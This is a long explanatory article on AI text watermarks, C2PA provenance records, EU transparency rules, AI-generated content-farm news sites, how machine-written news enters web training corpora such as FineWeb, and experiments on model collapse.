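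These choices affect American newsrooms such as Cleveland.com in Ohio, which drafts stories with an in-house version of ChatGPT. Its text is probably unmarked unless the paper has opted in to watermarking. If it used a current Claude model, its drafts would be watermarked.

A European newspaper that builds its own drafting tool may also have duties under Article 50(2). Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation is a provider if it develops a generative system in-house and puts it into service under its own name. The provider may rely on the watermark of the company whose model it uses, but it remains responsible for showing that the result complies. A publisher building agents like those at Mediahuis would need to check whether the underlying model marks its text by default.

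By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the provider half of the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The law also applies to non-signatories, but they must demonstrate compliance another way.

Each company's detector detects only that company's watermark, so an editor who gets a negative result from Anthropic's detector still doesn't know whether ChatGPT wrote the text. IPTC notes that checkers currently have to try the providers one by one. Signatories to the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists options for this, including a common interface that sends each query to the right detector and a shared detector run by several companies.

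### Counting favoured words

In the simplest kind of watermark, a secret rule selects a set of favoured words before the model picks each word, and the software slightly raises their probability. The selection depends on the preceding words, so the rule might favour "shut" at one point in the library story and "closed" at another.

Someone who knows the rule can count how many favoured words a text contains and compare the total with chance:

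z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words counted, G is the number of favoured words among them, and γ is the share expected by chance. The result, z, says how many standard deviations the count is above the chance level. (Real systems count tokens rather than words.)

If the watermarking rule favours half the vocabulary at each step, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured words has a z-score of 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

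According to the engineering guide *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance*, a detector with a threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts and catch about 98.4% of marked texts of roughly 200 tokens. These figures apply only to unedited model output.

If ordinary editing replaces half of the 200 words, the 100 surviving words should include about 65 favoured ones, and the 100 new words about 50 by chance. The expected count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1. About 20 of every 1,000 human-written columns would score at least that high by chance, so an editor who treated 2.1 as proof would wrongly accuse their writers.

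Length can make up for some of this. The table assumes that 65% of the model's words are favoured, as in the example.

| Words in the text | z before editing | z after editors replace half the words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

On these numbers, a heavily edited 800-word article would be as easy to identify as an unedited 200-word one. Editing could weaken detection more than this, because the rule depends on the preceding words, so changing one word can affect how the detector scores the next few.

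Mixed text causes a different problem, because the human-written words weaken the watermark's signal. If a model writes a 200-word summary above 600 words by Ruiz, the whole page should contain about 430 favoured words, against 400 expected by chance, which gives a z of only 2.1. Testing the summary alone would give 4.2. An editor who doesn't know which part to test could check each section separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

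### How SynthID-Text chooses words

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text runs a small knockout tournament for each word.

The software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. The key and the last few words of the text determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the higher scorer in each pair, choosing at random if they tie. It pairs the winners again with new scores until one word is left. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates.

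Anthropic explains why the watermark is sparser in factual passages with the example of a model that has just written "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*". All eight candidates for the next word will almost certainly be "Mathematica", so the tournament can't change the result. A council story is full of names, vote counts and quotations that the model should copy exactly, so a detector will probably find less of the watermark in it than in an opinion column of the same length.

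To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. In unmarked text, each score is like the toss of a fair coin. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the corresponding formula:

z = (average score − ½) / √(1 / (4mn))

Here m is the number of rounds and n is the number of tokens. With three rounds and 200 tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so an average of 0.58 would give a z-score of about 3.9. According to BLOPIG, Anthropic hasn't published its settings, so outsiders can't calculate how much text its detector needs.

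Companies' results are also hard to compare. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks, so providers will rely at first on their own tests. According to Southern, OpenAI's tests show that editing can weaken its watermark, as expected from the arithmetic above.

### Short texts and writing quality

The Code requires a watermark only in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many of the worst errors in news are shorter than that. The false quotation that the New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre was a few sentences long, and so were the ones in Ars Technica's story. Even if the chatbot had watermarked its answer, the copied sentences would have been too short for a detector to find the watermark, and the reporter's own words around them would have made it even harder to detect.

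Writing quality is one reason for the threshold. Some critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The critics' argument applies best to the simple watermark, which raises some words' probabilities and could make a model choose a slightly worse word. Anthropic says its method leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of randomness. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players still move unpredictably, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards.

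Anthropic found no effect of watermarking on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. It also summarises two Google DeepMind tests. In one, some Gemini users received watermarked answers, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from other users'. In the other, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

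This is fairly good evidence that ordinary users won't notice the watermark. But both companies were testing their own systems, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect. A thumbs-up is also weak evidence that a news story is accurate. In an independent test, a model could write council stories from the same transcripts with and without the watermark, and editors who didn't know which were which could count the errors.

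### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The watermarks described above depend on the software that picks each word, and with a downloaded model the user supplies that software, so the developer can't guarantee that the software will add a watermark.

The Code does little about this. Its first draft would have imposed firm duties on signatories that supply models, but the final version only encourages them to build in marking, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). After the second draft, the human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. The final wording follows the Act, which puts its duties on the providers of complete AI systems.

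A company that builds a writing tool on an open-weight model and offers it in the EU still has to mark the output. But someone running the model privately to fill an anonymous news site may be outside Europe and hard to find. Companies that collect web pages for training therefore can't treat an unmarked page as human-written.

### Signed records under C2PA

A signed record is a statement of origin that accompanies a text or file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The Code requires AI companies to add digitally signed, time-stamped metadata where the format allows it, and IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits this description.

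Suppose the Alder Falls paper signs a PDF of the library story. Its software writes a record stating, for example, that the paper created the file on Tuesday and used AI to draft it. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out different if anyone altered the contents. The paper then signs the record and the hash with a private key that only it holds. A certificate from an outside body links the matching public key to the paper's name.

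A reader's software can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed the vote from 4–3 to 5–2, the hashes won't match. The signature also shows whose key signed the record, but the reader has to trust the body that issued the certificate.

The signer could also be an AI company. Anthropic attaches signed records to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check them with a free tool. These records show that Claude processed the file, but not which newspaper published it. IPTC expects publishers to be able to add their own details to a C2PA record. WITNESS warns that it is unclear which details in signed metadata count as personal data. This could matter to a reporter who needs to protect a source or work under a pseudonym.

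Plain text is harder to sign than an image. A PDF can hold a record inside the file, and a web page can link to one stored elsewhere. Software can also encode a record in invisible characters. But Freshfields reports that the Code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata and therefore accepts a watermark alone.

Copying text can separate it from its signed record. If a reader pastes three paragraphs of the library story into an email, the record usually stays behind with the file or page. The record may also be lost when another newspaper reprints the story through its own publishing system, or when a crawler's filtering software keeps only the body text. Even if the record survives, the old hash won't match once someone changes the headline or trims a paragraph. The second newspaper could sign its own version and refer to the original, but only if its software supports this.

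Unlike a signed record, a watermark stays in copied text and can survive some editing, but it can't carry the publisher's name or a list of changes as a signed record can.

News organisations have mostly used C2PA for photographs and video, and it is unclear whether any major newspaper routinely signs the text of its articles. Several news sites in Lithuania and Greece, including Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia.gr, have signed the half of the Code for publishers and other users of AI. That half is about visible labels and doesn't commit them to cryptographically signing their articles.

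### Authorship, publisher and truth

People may check a mark to find out whether a model wrote a text, who published it, or whether it is true. A mark that helps with one of these may be useless for the others.

| Question | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model write this? | Can show that a particular company's model probably processed it | Only if the signer recorded it honestly |
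| Who published it? | No | Identifies the signer |
| Is it true? | No | No |

A positive result from Anthropic's detector means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the article or heavily edited it. *Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, argues that coverage of the policy as a milestone for AI transparency overstates the policy's scope.

A watermark could still be better evidence than a Pangram flag in a dispute like the one over Jonathan Alpert's essay, because the test doesn't depend on the writer's style. If one were found in his submitted draft, he would struggle to claim that he used no AI. A negative result wouldn't clear him, since he could have used another company's model or an older one.

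A signature does more to show who published something. If *Science* had signed and time-stamped the article by the false Caroline Williams, that could have helped readers of the Earth.com copy see that the article had appeared in *Science* first. The signature would not have exposed the impostor, because *Science* really had published the article under the false name.

A valid signature might make a false story look more reliable. If the Alder Falls paper signed its Tuesday article, the record would correctly show that the text, including the remark by the invented library patron, had not changed since. The paper could sign a corrected version on Thursday, but the signature on any saved copy of Tuesday's article would still be valid.

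## Automated news sites and the web crawls used for training

A signature identifies an article's publisher, but some publishers invent their writers. Brown Brothers Media, run by the Australian brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, buys established websites on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company has filled these sites with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month.

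### Brown Brothers Media

The brothers set up in Vietnam, where labour was cheap, and paid gig workers in Southeast Asia to write for them until AI could do the job, according to AV Club's *Read This*. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024. A year later it claimed more than 50 million page views a month. Outsiders can't easily verify that figure, but it would put the company ahead of NPR, the American public radio network.

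Justin Brown admitted to Futurism that before May 2026 the sites had used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with false credentials. Tobitt quotes his statement, which adds "That was wrong". Apparently nobody read the opening of one April 2026 Space Daily article before publication, because it began with the model's message that it had its verified sources and would now write the article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks".

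In May the company dropped the invented names, began removing or correcting old articles and published editorial standards. It now says human editors approve everything. But Futurism found articles that still appeared to be fully AI-generated under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team", including personal essays about experiences a team couldn't have had. Other bylines seemed to belong to real people but appeared on an implausible number of stories, with details that contradicted one another. The company discloses its AI use in its editorial policies, so a reader who arrives at an article from Google would probably never see the disclosure.

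Most of the traffic seems to have come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers' sites often filled the top of Google News' "For You" tab with slight variations on one story. Before the investigation appeared, Google gave the reporters only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That apparently changed afterwards, and by 30 September Brown Brothers had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. It had already deleted large amounts of content when the reporters began asking questions.

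Google had similar power over Clickout Media, a British company that bought news sites to promote online casinos and replaced some of their journalists with AI. After Press Gazette exposed it in March 2026, Google dropped some of the sites from its results, which effectively shut them down. A search company can evidently punish such publishers faster than any labelling law. But Google then removed Press Gazette's exposé from its index because of a bogus copyright complaint, as Ponsford (2026) recounts in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*.

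### Quartz and the Philadelphia and New Jersey sites

Quartz is a respected business title with a newsletter operation, owned since 2025 by the Canadian software company Redbrick. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that nearly all the daily reporting on its website carried the byline of Cris Tolomia, who appears to be a digital marketing expert. Tolomia published at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewrites of other outlets' work.

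Tolomia could read a day's 52 articles, about 20,000 words, once in an hour and a half, but would have only nine minutes to check each one in an eight-hour day. The site gives no photograph, biography or email address for Tolomia, so readers can't easily report errors to the person named on the article. Quartz's newsletters, by contrast, seem to contain original journalism.

For *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) spent months following four news sites they suspected of using AI: centraljersey.com, the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times and the South Philly Review. On centraljersey.com, the names of at least three former journalists appeared on recent articles they hadn't written, beside photographs of other people. Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier, found his byline on a story about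 Lionel Messi. Another of the journalists, Ken Downey Jr., had left nearly seven years earlier.

This is worse than what happened to Kaitlin Durbin in Cleveland, because she still worked for the paper and got her name removed after one post on X. It can also hurt people who are no longer connected with the site. Andrew Martins, who last wrote for the Central Jersey papers in 2018, is looking for work in journalism, and an editor who searches his name may find a stock market report he had nothing to do with. His author page includes none of his award-winning articles. The site's papers include the Princeton Packet, founded in 1786, so its domain name has a reputation that its recent articles may not deserve.

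### How many such sites there are

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, keeps the best-known count of what it calls AI content farms. According to The Decoder, a site qualifies if a substantial share of its content is AI-generated, it doesn't disclose this, and its presentation would lead readers to assume people wrote the articles. Pangram's software flags candidate sites, and analysts review them and remove false positives.

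*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) listed 3,006 sites in the tracker when it was last updated on 17 March 2026. *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (Plagiarism Today, August 2026) gives the latest count as over 3,700, up from 277 in June 2023. NewsGuard had put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month, but the March and August counts imply only about 150 a month, so either growth slowed or the list lags behind what the software finds.

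The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has counted far more sites than NewsGuard. His list of AI-generated news sites in French grew from about 75 in May 2024 to over 15,000 in July 2026, according to The Media Online (2026). NewsGuard's total covers several languages, so either the two counts are based on different standards or NewsGuard is missing most of the sites. NewsGuard's definition does exclude some sites. A site that discloses its AI use somewhere, as Brown Brothers now does, might no longer qualify even if every article is machine-written.

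A count of sites also gives little idea of how many articles they publish or how many people read them. New sites cost almost nothing to start. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, investigated the South Florida Standard, a site with AI-generated reporters and articles rewritten from real outlets. According to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026), the man behind it ran 17 similar sites around the United States, and starting one takes only a $10 domain name and a text prompt. Kennedy noticed a sudden increase in such sites around Boston in autumn 2026, with four AI networks covering the town of Lexington alone.

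### How much of the new web is machine-written

Estimates for the web as a whole vary much more than those for newspapers, mainly because they count different things. Fast Company (2025) reports the most quoted estimate, from the analytics firm Graphite, as showing that AI now produces more articles than humans. Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of it to a model. The numbers of AI-generated and human-written articles became roughly equal in late 2024 and then stayed that way.

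Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, tested 900,000 pages that its crawler first saw in April 2025, taking one from each website. Its own detector found some AI text on about 74% of them but classified only 2.5% as purely AI-written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Jonáš Doležal and colleagues, probably gives the best estimate published in 2026. They drew new websites from the Internet Archive and tested them with the AI-text detector Pangram.

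| Estimate | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles in Common Crawl | More than half AI text | About 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages, one per site | Any AI text | 74% |
| Ahrefs | The same pages | Only AI text | 2.5% |
| Doležal and colleagues | New websites in the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |

Graphite measured its detector's false positive rate at 4.2%, which is high but can't explain a result near 50%. Correcting for it with the formula used for the newspaper audit gives about 48%. A bigger problem is that Graphite's sample contains only pages that Common Crawl could collect. If newspapers block Common Crawl's crawler and marketing sites don't, the sample will understate the human share of articles on the web. For someone building a training corpus from Common Crawl, though, the share within Common Crawl is the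 relevant one.

None of these samples is limited to news. The 9% found in American newspapers is a better estimate for ordinary newspapers, while the higher figures better reflect the many marketing pages, product guides and automated sites on the web.

### From Common Crawl to FineWeb

FineWeb is a public web corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. The first version contained 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from 2013, and later versions added newer snapshots. Guilherme Penedo and his colleagues documented how they built it, so a reader can follow an article from Space Daily through each step.

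A blocklist first removes addresses known for malware or pornography, and Space Daily is known for neither. Extraction software then strips out the menus, and a language classifier keeps the remaining text if its score for English is high enough.

The next rules concern the form of the text. They remove pages that have too few words, repeat themselves, or consist mostly of short lines or lines without closing punctuation. They work well against lists of links and broken pages. A machine-written article has complete sentences and tidy paragraphs, so it should pass more easily than some human writing, such as a small paper's list of school sports results. Even the stray message at the top of the Space Daily article is a punctuated English sentence.

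These filtering rules also don't check whether content is false. EFF, a digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF experts within two months, and none of them exists. Nothing in the form of those quotations would cause a filter to reject them.

Deduplication comes after that. The software breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and uses a shortcut called MinHash to estimate how many two pages share. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that it treats them as duplicates is

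P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Here s is the number of sequences the pages have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. The software almost always finds the match when s is 0.9, and finds it 77% of the time when s is 0.75.

If a model changes every tenth word of an article from the Alder Falls paper, each change alters five sequences, so half of the original sequences disappear and as many new ones replace them. Then s is one third, and the chance of detection is only 0.2%. Sites like the South Florida Standard normally rewrite articles much more heavily than this. Their versions of a real story can therefore enter the corpus alongside the original, and if ten sites each add one, a model will train on the same facts eleven times.

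Some corpus builders also score pages for quality. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had the Llama 3 model rate about 460,000 pages for educational value. It then trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to select 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Another group of researchers filtered its corpus, DCLM, with a classifier whose examples of good text came partly from a collection written mostly by GPT-4. DCLM's pages date from before 2023, when the web contained little chatbot text. But if someone applied the same classifier to a newer crawl, it might select pages because they resemble GPT-4's writing.

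The evidence that AI text gets through the filters is indirect. Penedo and his colleagues counted phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in the text from each crawl. These phrases appeared at a roughly constant rate until early 2023, then became much more frequent. People also write "delve", and newer models may avoid it, so the percentage of AI text can't be calculated from these counts. But the increase makes it unlikely that ordinary filters keep out most machine-written pages.

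### How much of a corpus is news

In 2023, The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI categorised the websites in C4, a corpus that Google built from a single web crawl in April 2019. News and media made up about 13% of the content they could categorise, behind business and technology, and half of the ten largest sites were news outlets. FineWeb draws on many more crawls and may have a different mix of content.

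If 13% of a new corpus were news and 9% of that news were partly or wholly machine-written, machine-written or mixed news would make up about 1.2% of the corpus. Based on estimates for the whole web, most of the AI text in such a corpus would come from other sources. But news matters for more than its volume, since the local paper's article and any rewrites of it may be the only pages about a small town's council vote.

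### Publishers that block crawlers

Many newspapers ask AI crawlers to stay away. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and two co-authors compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. They found that 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share was 23% in September 2023.

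Automated sites differ from misinformation sites, but their owners have even less reason to block crawlers. They depend on search traffic and have no expensive reporting to protect. A site that rewrites other outlets' articles would also have trouble selling licences to its content.

Take 1,000 new pages, of which 100 are machine-written. If half of the 900 human pages block the crawler and none of the machine-written ones do, the crawler collects 450 human pages and 100 machine-written ones. The machine share rises from 10% to 18%, although nobody has published another AI article. In general,

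machine share = pk / (pk + (1 − p)h)

where p is the machine share before collection, k is the fraction of machine-written pages that end up in the corpus, and h is the same fraction for human pages.

With the rates Steinacker-Olsztyn measured, the result would be about 20%. That probably overstates the effect, because a site that blocks one AI crawler may still allow Common Crawl's. Blocking also can't remove articles that a crawler copied years ago.

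Suppose the corpus builder has a filter that removes 80% of the machine-written pages and wrongly drops 1% of the human ones. That leaves 20 machine-written pages and about 446 human ones, so the machine share falls to about 4%. If the filter catches only 40%, as might happen with text from a model that wasn't in its training data, the share is still 12%. Used alone, a quality classifier that keeps 10% of human pages but 15% of machine-written ones, because it scores their style higher, would raise the share to 25%.

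Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, and nobody can expect them to give their work away to improve someone else's corpus. But as more publishers block crawlers, developers who rely on free pages will depend more on sites that nobody edits.

### Errors that outlast their corrections

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly every month and keeps the old ones, so a corrected article doesn't replace the uncorrected copy. When Hugging Face built FineWeb from these snapshots, it removed duplicates only within each one, because removing them across all snapshots gave worse results. FineWeb can therefore contain both versions. If the publisher deletes the article instead of correcting it, the false version may be the only one left.

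The longer an error stays up, the more likely a crawler is to copy it. If a crawler visits a page once a month at a random time, it has about a 7% chance of copying an error that stays up for two days, as the false quotations at Ars Technica did by one account. For the Poilievre quotation, which the New York Times corrected after 17 days, the chance is about 57%. The impostor's article in *Science* was online for 89 days, long enough for two or three visits. Common Crawl doesn't visit every page every month, so the real chances are lower.

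Publishers can't count on getting old articles removed from web crawls. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that Common Crawl still held articles publishers had asked it to remove, and that its archive files seemed to have stayed unchanged since 2016. Brown Brothers' mass deletions will likewise have had little effect on earlier snapshots. The deletions can hide the company's invented experts from readers and reporters, but a training corpus built from those snapshots will still include them.

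Correcting an error on the live page may not undo it. The blog post *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* repeated a story from a site called The Editorial. The blogger then learned that The Editorial's own newsroom appeared to be AI-generated, and that some of the newspapers it had listed as closed still seemed to exist. The post now opens with a frank correction, but the false headline remains above it, so a model trained on the page has to predict both.

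Old snapshots preserve good journalism too. Martins's award-winning reports have gone from centraljersey.com, but Common Crawl may have copied them before the site changed.

### Keeping machine-written news out of a corpus

Running a detector on every page is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive for trillions of tokens, and even a small error rate affects a lot of text. Wrongly dropping 1% of a corpus the size of FineWeb would discard 150 billion tokens. Judging whole sites makes more sense. If Pangram flags 40 of 50 articles by different writers, the site almost certainly uses AI, even if a few of the flags are wrong. An analyst can then confirm it, as at NewsGuard, and the corpus builder can drop every page from the site. This works for a content farm but not for a local paper that runs a few AI articles among its own reporting, because the corpus builder must either keep the AI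 articles or lose the human-written ones.

Lists of trusted sources exclude most content farms without a detector, but domain names can be sold. Someone who listed Quartz, Space Daily and centraljersey.com in 2019 and never revised the list would now also be collecting the new owners' articles. Each entry needs an end date, and someone has to check for changes of ownership. A list of famous titles would also leave out The Lexington Observer, whose human reporters compete with those four AI networks, so models would learn about Lexington mostly from the networks.

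Developers can license archives from publishers that block crawlers. The contract can also require a feed of corrections and a field in each record that marks AI drafts, neither of which a crawl can provide. But licensed text may still be machine-written, and anyone who licensed Advance's archive would get its AI-written weather stories too. Small papers may also lack the staff to negotiate licences, and small developers may be unable to afford them.

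Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the cleanest choice. FineWeb's snapshots are sorted by date, so a developer can stop at the last one before the release. The crawl date is a better guide than the date on the page, which a website can change. Older text contains errors and some automated earnings reports, but very little writing from language models. However, a model trained only on this text would need retrieval or newer data to answer questions about later events, and the gap grows every year.

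Publisher labels would be the easiest remedy if they were common, but only 3.5% of flagged articles in the newspaper audit had one. At that rate, removing labelled articles in the example of 1,000 pages would take out three or four of the 100 machine-written pages and leave their share at about 18%. Corpus builders could use watermarks to catch some of the rest if they had access to the detectors.

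Based on current evidence, I expect the best results from combining old crawls for most of the text, licensed or regularly reviewed sources for recent news, and site-level detection for anything else a builder takes from the open web.

 

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia, one of the largest sources in most web corpora, tries to control its text before anyone collects it. In March 2026 the volunteers who run the English edition prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to help translate articles from other editions, if they check the result.

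The rule is stricter than those of most newsrooms because it excludes machine-written articles even after careful human review. It is also hard to enforce. In 2024, Creston Brooks and two colleagues found that detectors set to flag 1% of older English articles flagged over 5% of newly created ones. Style alone is weak evidence that an editor broke the rule, for the same reasons as with Jonathan Alpert's essay.

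But Wikipedia's volunteers have more evidence to work with than a newspaper's readers do. Every change to an article is public, along with its time and the account that made it, so anyone can see whether someone pasted in 2,000 words at once and look through that account's other work. Volunteers can also check the cited sources. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to quickly delete a page that contains invented references or a chatbot's leftover messages to its user. The Space Daily article would have qualified for deletion because of its note about hyperlinks.

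Wikipedia's corrections also reach developers more easily, because it publishes regular copies of its full text for anyone to download. A developer who takes the latest copy gets the current version of each article and can look up the earlier ones. Like Wikipedia, Brown Brothers had written standards, which it adopted in May 2026, but readers had no edit history to help them check whether its editors followed them.

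## Experiments on models trained on machine-written text

Some machine-written news gets past the filters developers use to build web corpora. Researchers study the effect of such text by training one model on another's output, often called synthetic text, and testing the trained model on text from the original source. Depending on the experiment, the model gets steadily worse or learns several times faster.

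### The origin of the concern

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024, brought model collapse to wide attention. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set, had it write another, and so on.

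The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. Models trained only on synthetic text scored 20 to 28 points worse than the model trained on real articles. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. That comparison isn't quite fair, because these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

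Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, interpret the results in an earlier version of the paper as less severe. They say perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

In one sample, the prompt was about medieval English church towers. The model trained on real text continued with church architecture but gave one church two different dates. The next model put a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Four rounds later, the model was writing about something translated into more than 100 languages. The model that gave the church two dates had seen no synthetic text in this experiment, so ordinary hallucinations were present from the start, and later models learned from them.

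### Why rare cases disappear first

A model can't learn about something that never appears in its training text, and any finite sample leaves something out. If a subject makes up a share q of a model's output, the chance that a sample of M articles misses it completely is

chance of missing it = (1 − q)ᴹ

Suppose a model writes 1,000 local news articles to train the next model. A subject that comes up on average in one article in 100 has about a 0.004% chance of not appearing in any of them, while a subject that comes up in one in 1,000 has a 37% chance. If a subject doesn't appear, the next model has no examples of it and will probably stop writing about it, and only new human text can bring it back.

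Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original text and is usually much less varied. The researchers consider sampling the main cause, but collapse can also happen partly because a model is too simple to represent the original text or because training fails to find the best weights.

The same thing happens to a bell curve. Take 100 random values from one, fit a new bell curve to them, take 100 values from the new curve and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Those 100 values lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is 1% too low on average. Therefore

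expected variance after n generations = 0.99ⁿ × original variance

This leaves 90% of the variance after 10 generations and 37% after 100, when the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value. In the original curve, about one value in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the centre. In the narrower curve after 100 generations, if the centre is unchanged, only about one value in 1,000 is beyond that same distance from the centre.

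Most runs lose more variance than the average suggests, because a few wide curves raise the average. In about half of all runs, less than 13% of the original variance would be left after 100 generations. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The *Nature* paper's theorem uses a variance estimate that divides by 99 instead of 100, which makes it correct on average. The expected variance then stays at its original value, but the variance in any single run still converges to zero with probability 1.

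The number of samples determines how long model collapse takes. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the standard deviation of a bell curve shrinks to zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. The time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in a similarly simple setting, with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. These results are reassuring for common words, but much less so for rare ones, such as the name of a small-town councillor who appears in a dozen articles.

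### Adding new data instead of replacing the old

In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replaces the last, but on the web, old pages and old crawls remain available when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained sequences of small models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. After each round, they either replaced the data with the latest model's stories or added those stories to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so even the "real" data was machine-written.

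The table gives the average loss per token on the original kind of story. Lower is better.

| Model | First in the sequence | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth round of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91, which means its perplexity had tripled from about 6 to 18.

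When data accumulates, the fourth model trains on four times as much text as the first, so the slight improvement doesn't show that synthetic stories are good training material. But quantity alone can't explain the difference between the two methods, because the fourth GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.18 when the researchers trained it on an equally large set written entirely by the third.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression, which predicts a number by giving a weight to each of several inputs, to show why keeping the old data helps. They start with real examples in which the numbers to be predicted contain random noise, so the first fitted weights are slightly wrong. In the next round the inputs stay the same, but the fitted model supplies the numbers, with new noise added.

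Let eᵢ be the error that the noise from round i would cause in the weights by itself. If the new values replace the old ones, each fit inherits the previous mistakes and adds its own:

error in the weights after n rounds = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their variances add up. The expected squared error of the nth model is therefore n times that of the first.

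If the new examples join the old ones, the fit to all n batches is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n − 1 batches average out to the previous model's weights. The new batch gives the same weights plus eₙ. Averaging over all n batches therefore moves the result by only eₙ/n, and

error in the weights after n rounds = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

After n rounds, the expected squared error is now proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how large n gets.

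The next table gives each model's expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The training set grows at the same rate in the third and fourth columns, but in the third, the latest model generates all of it.

| Rounds | Same amount, all replaced | Growing amount, all replaced | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
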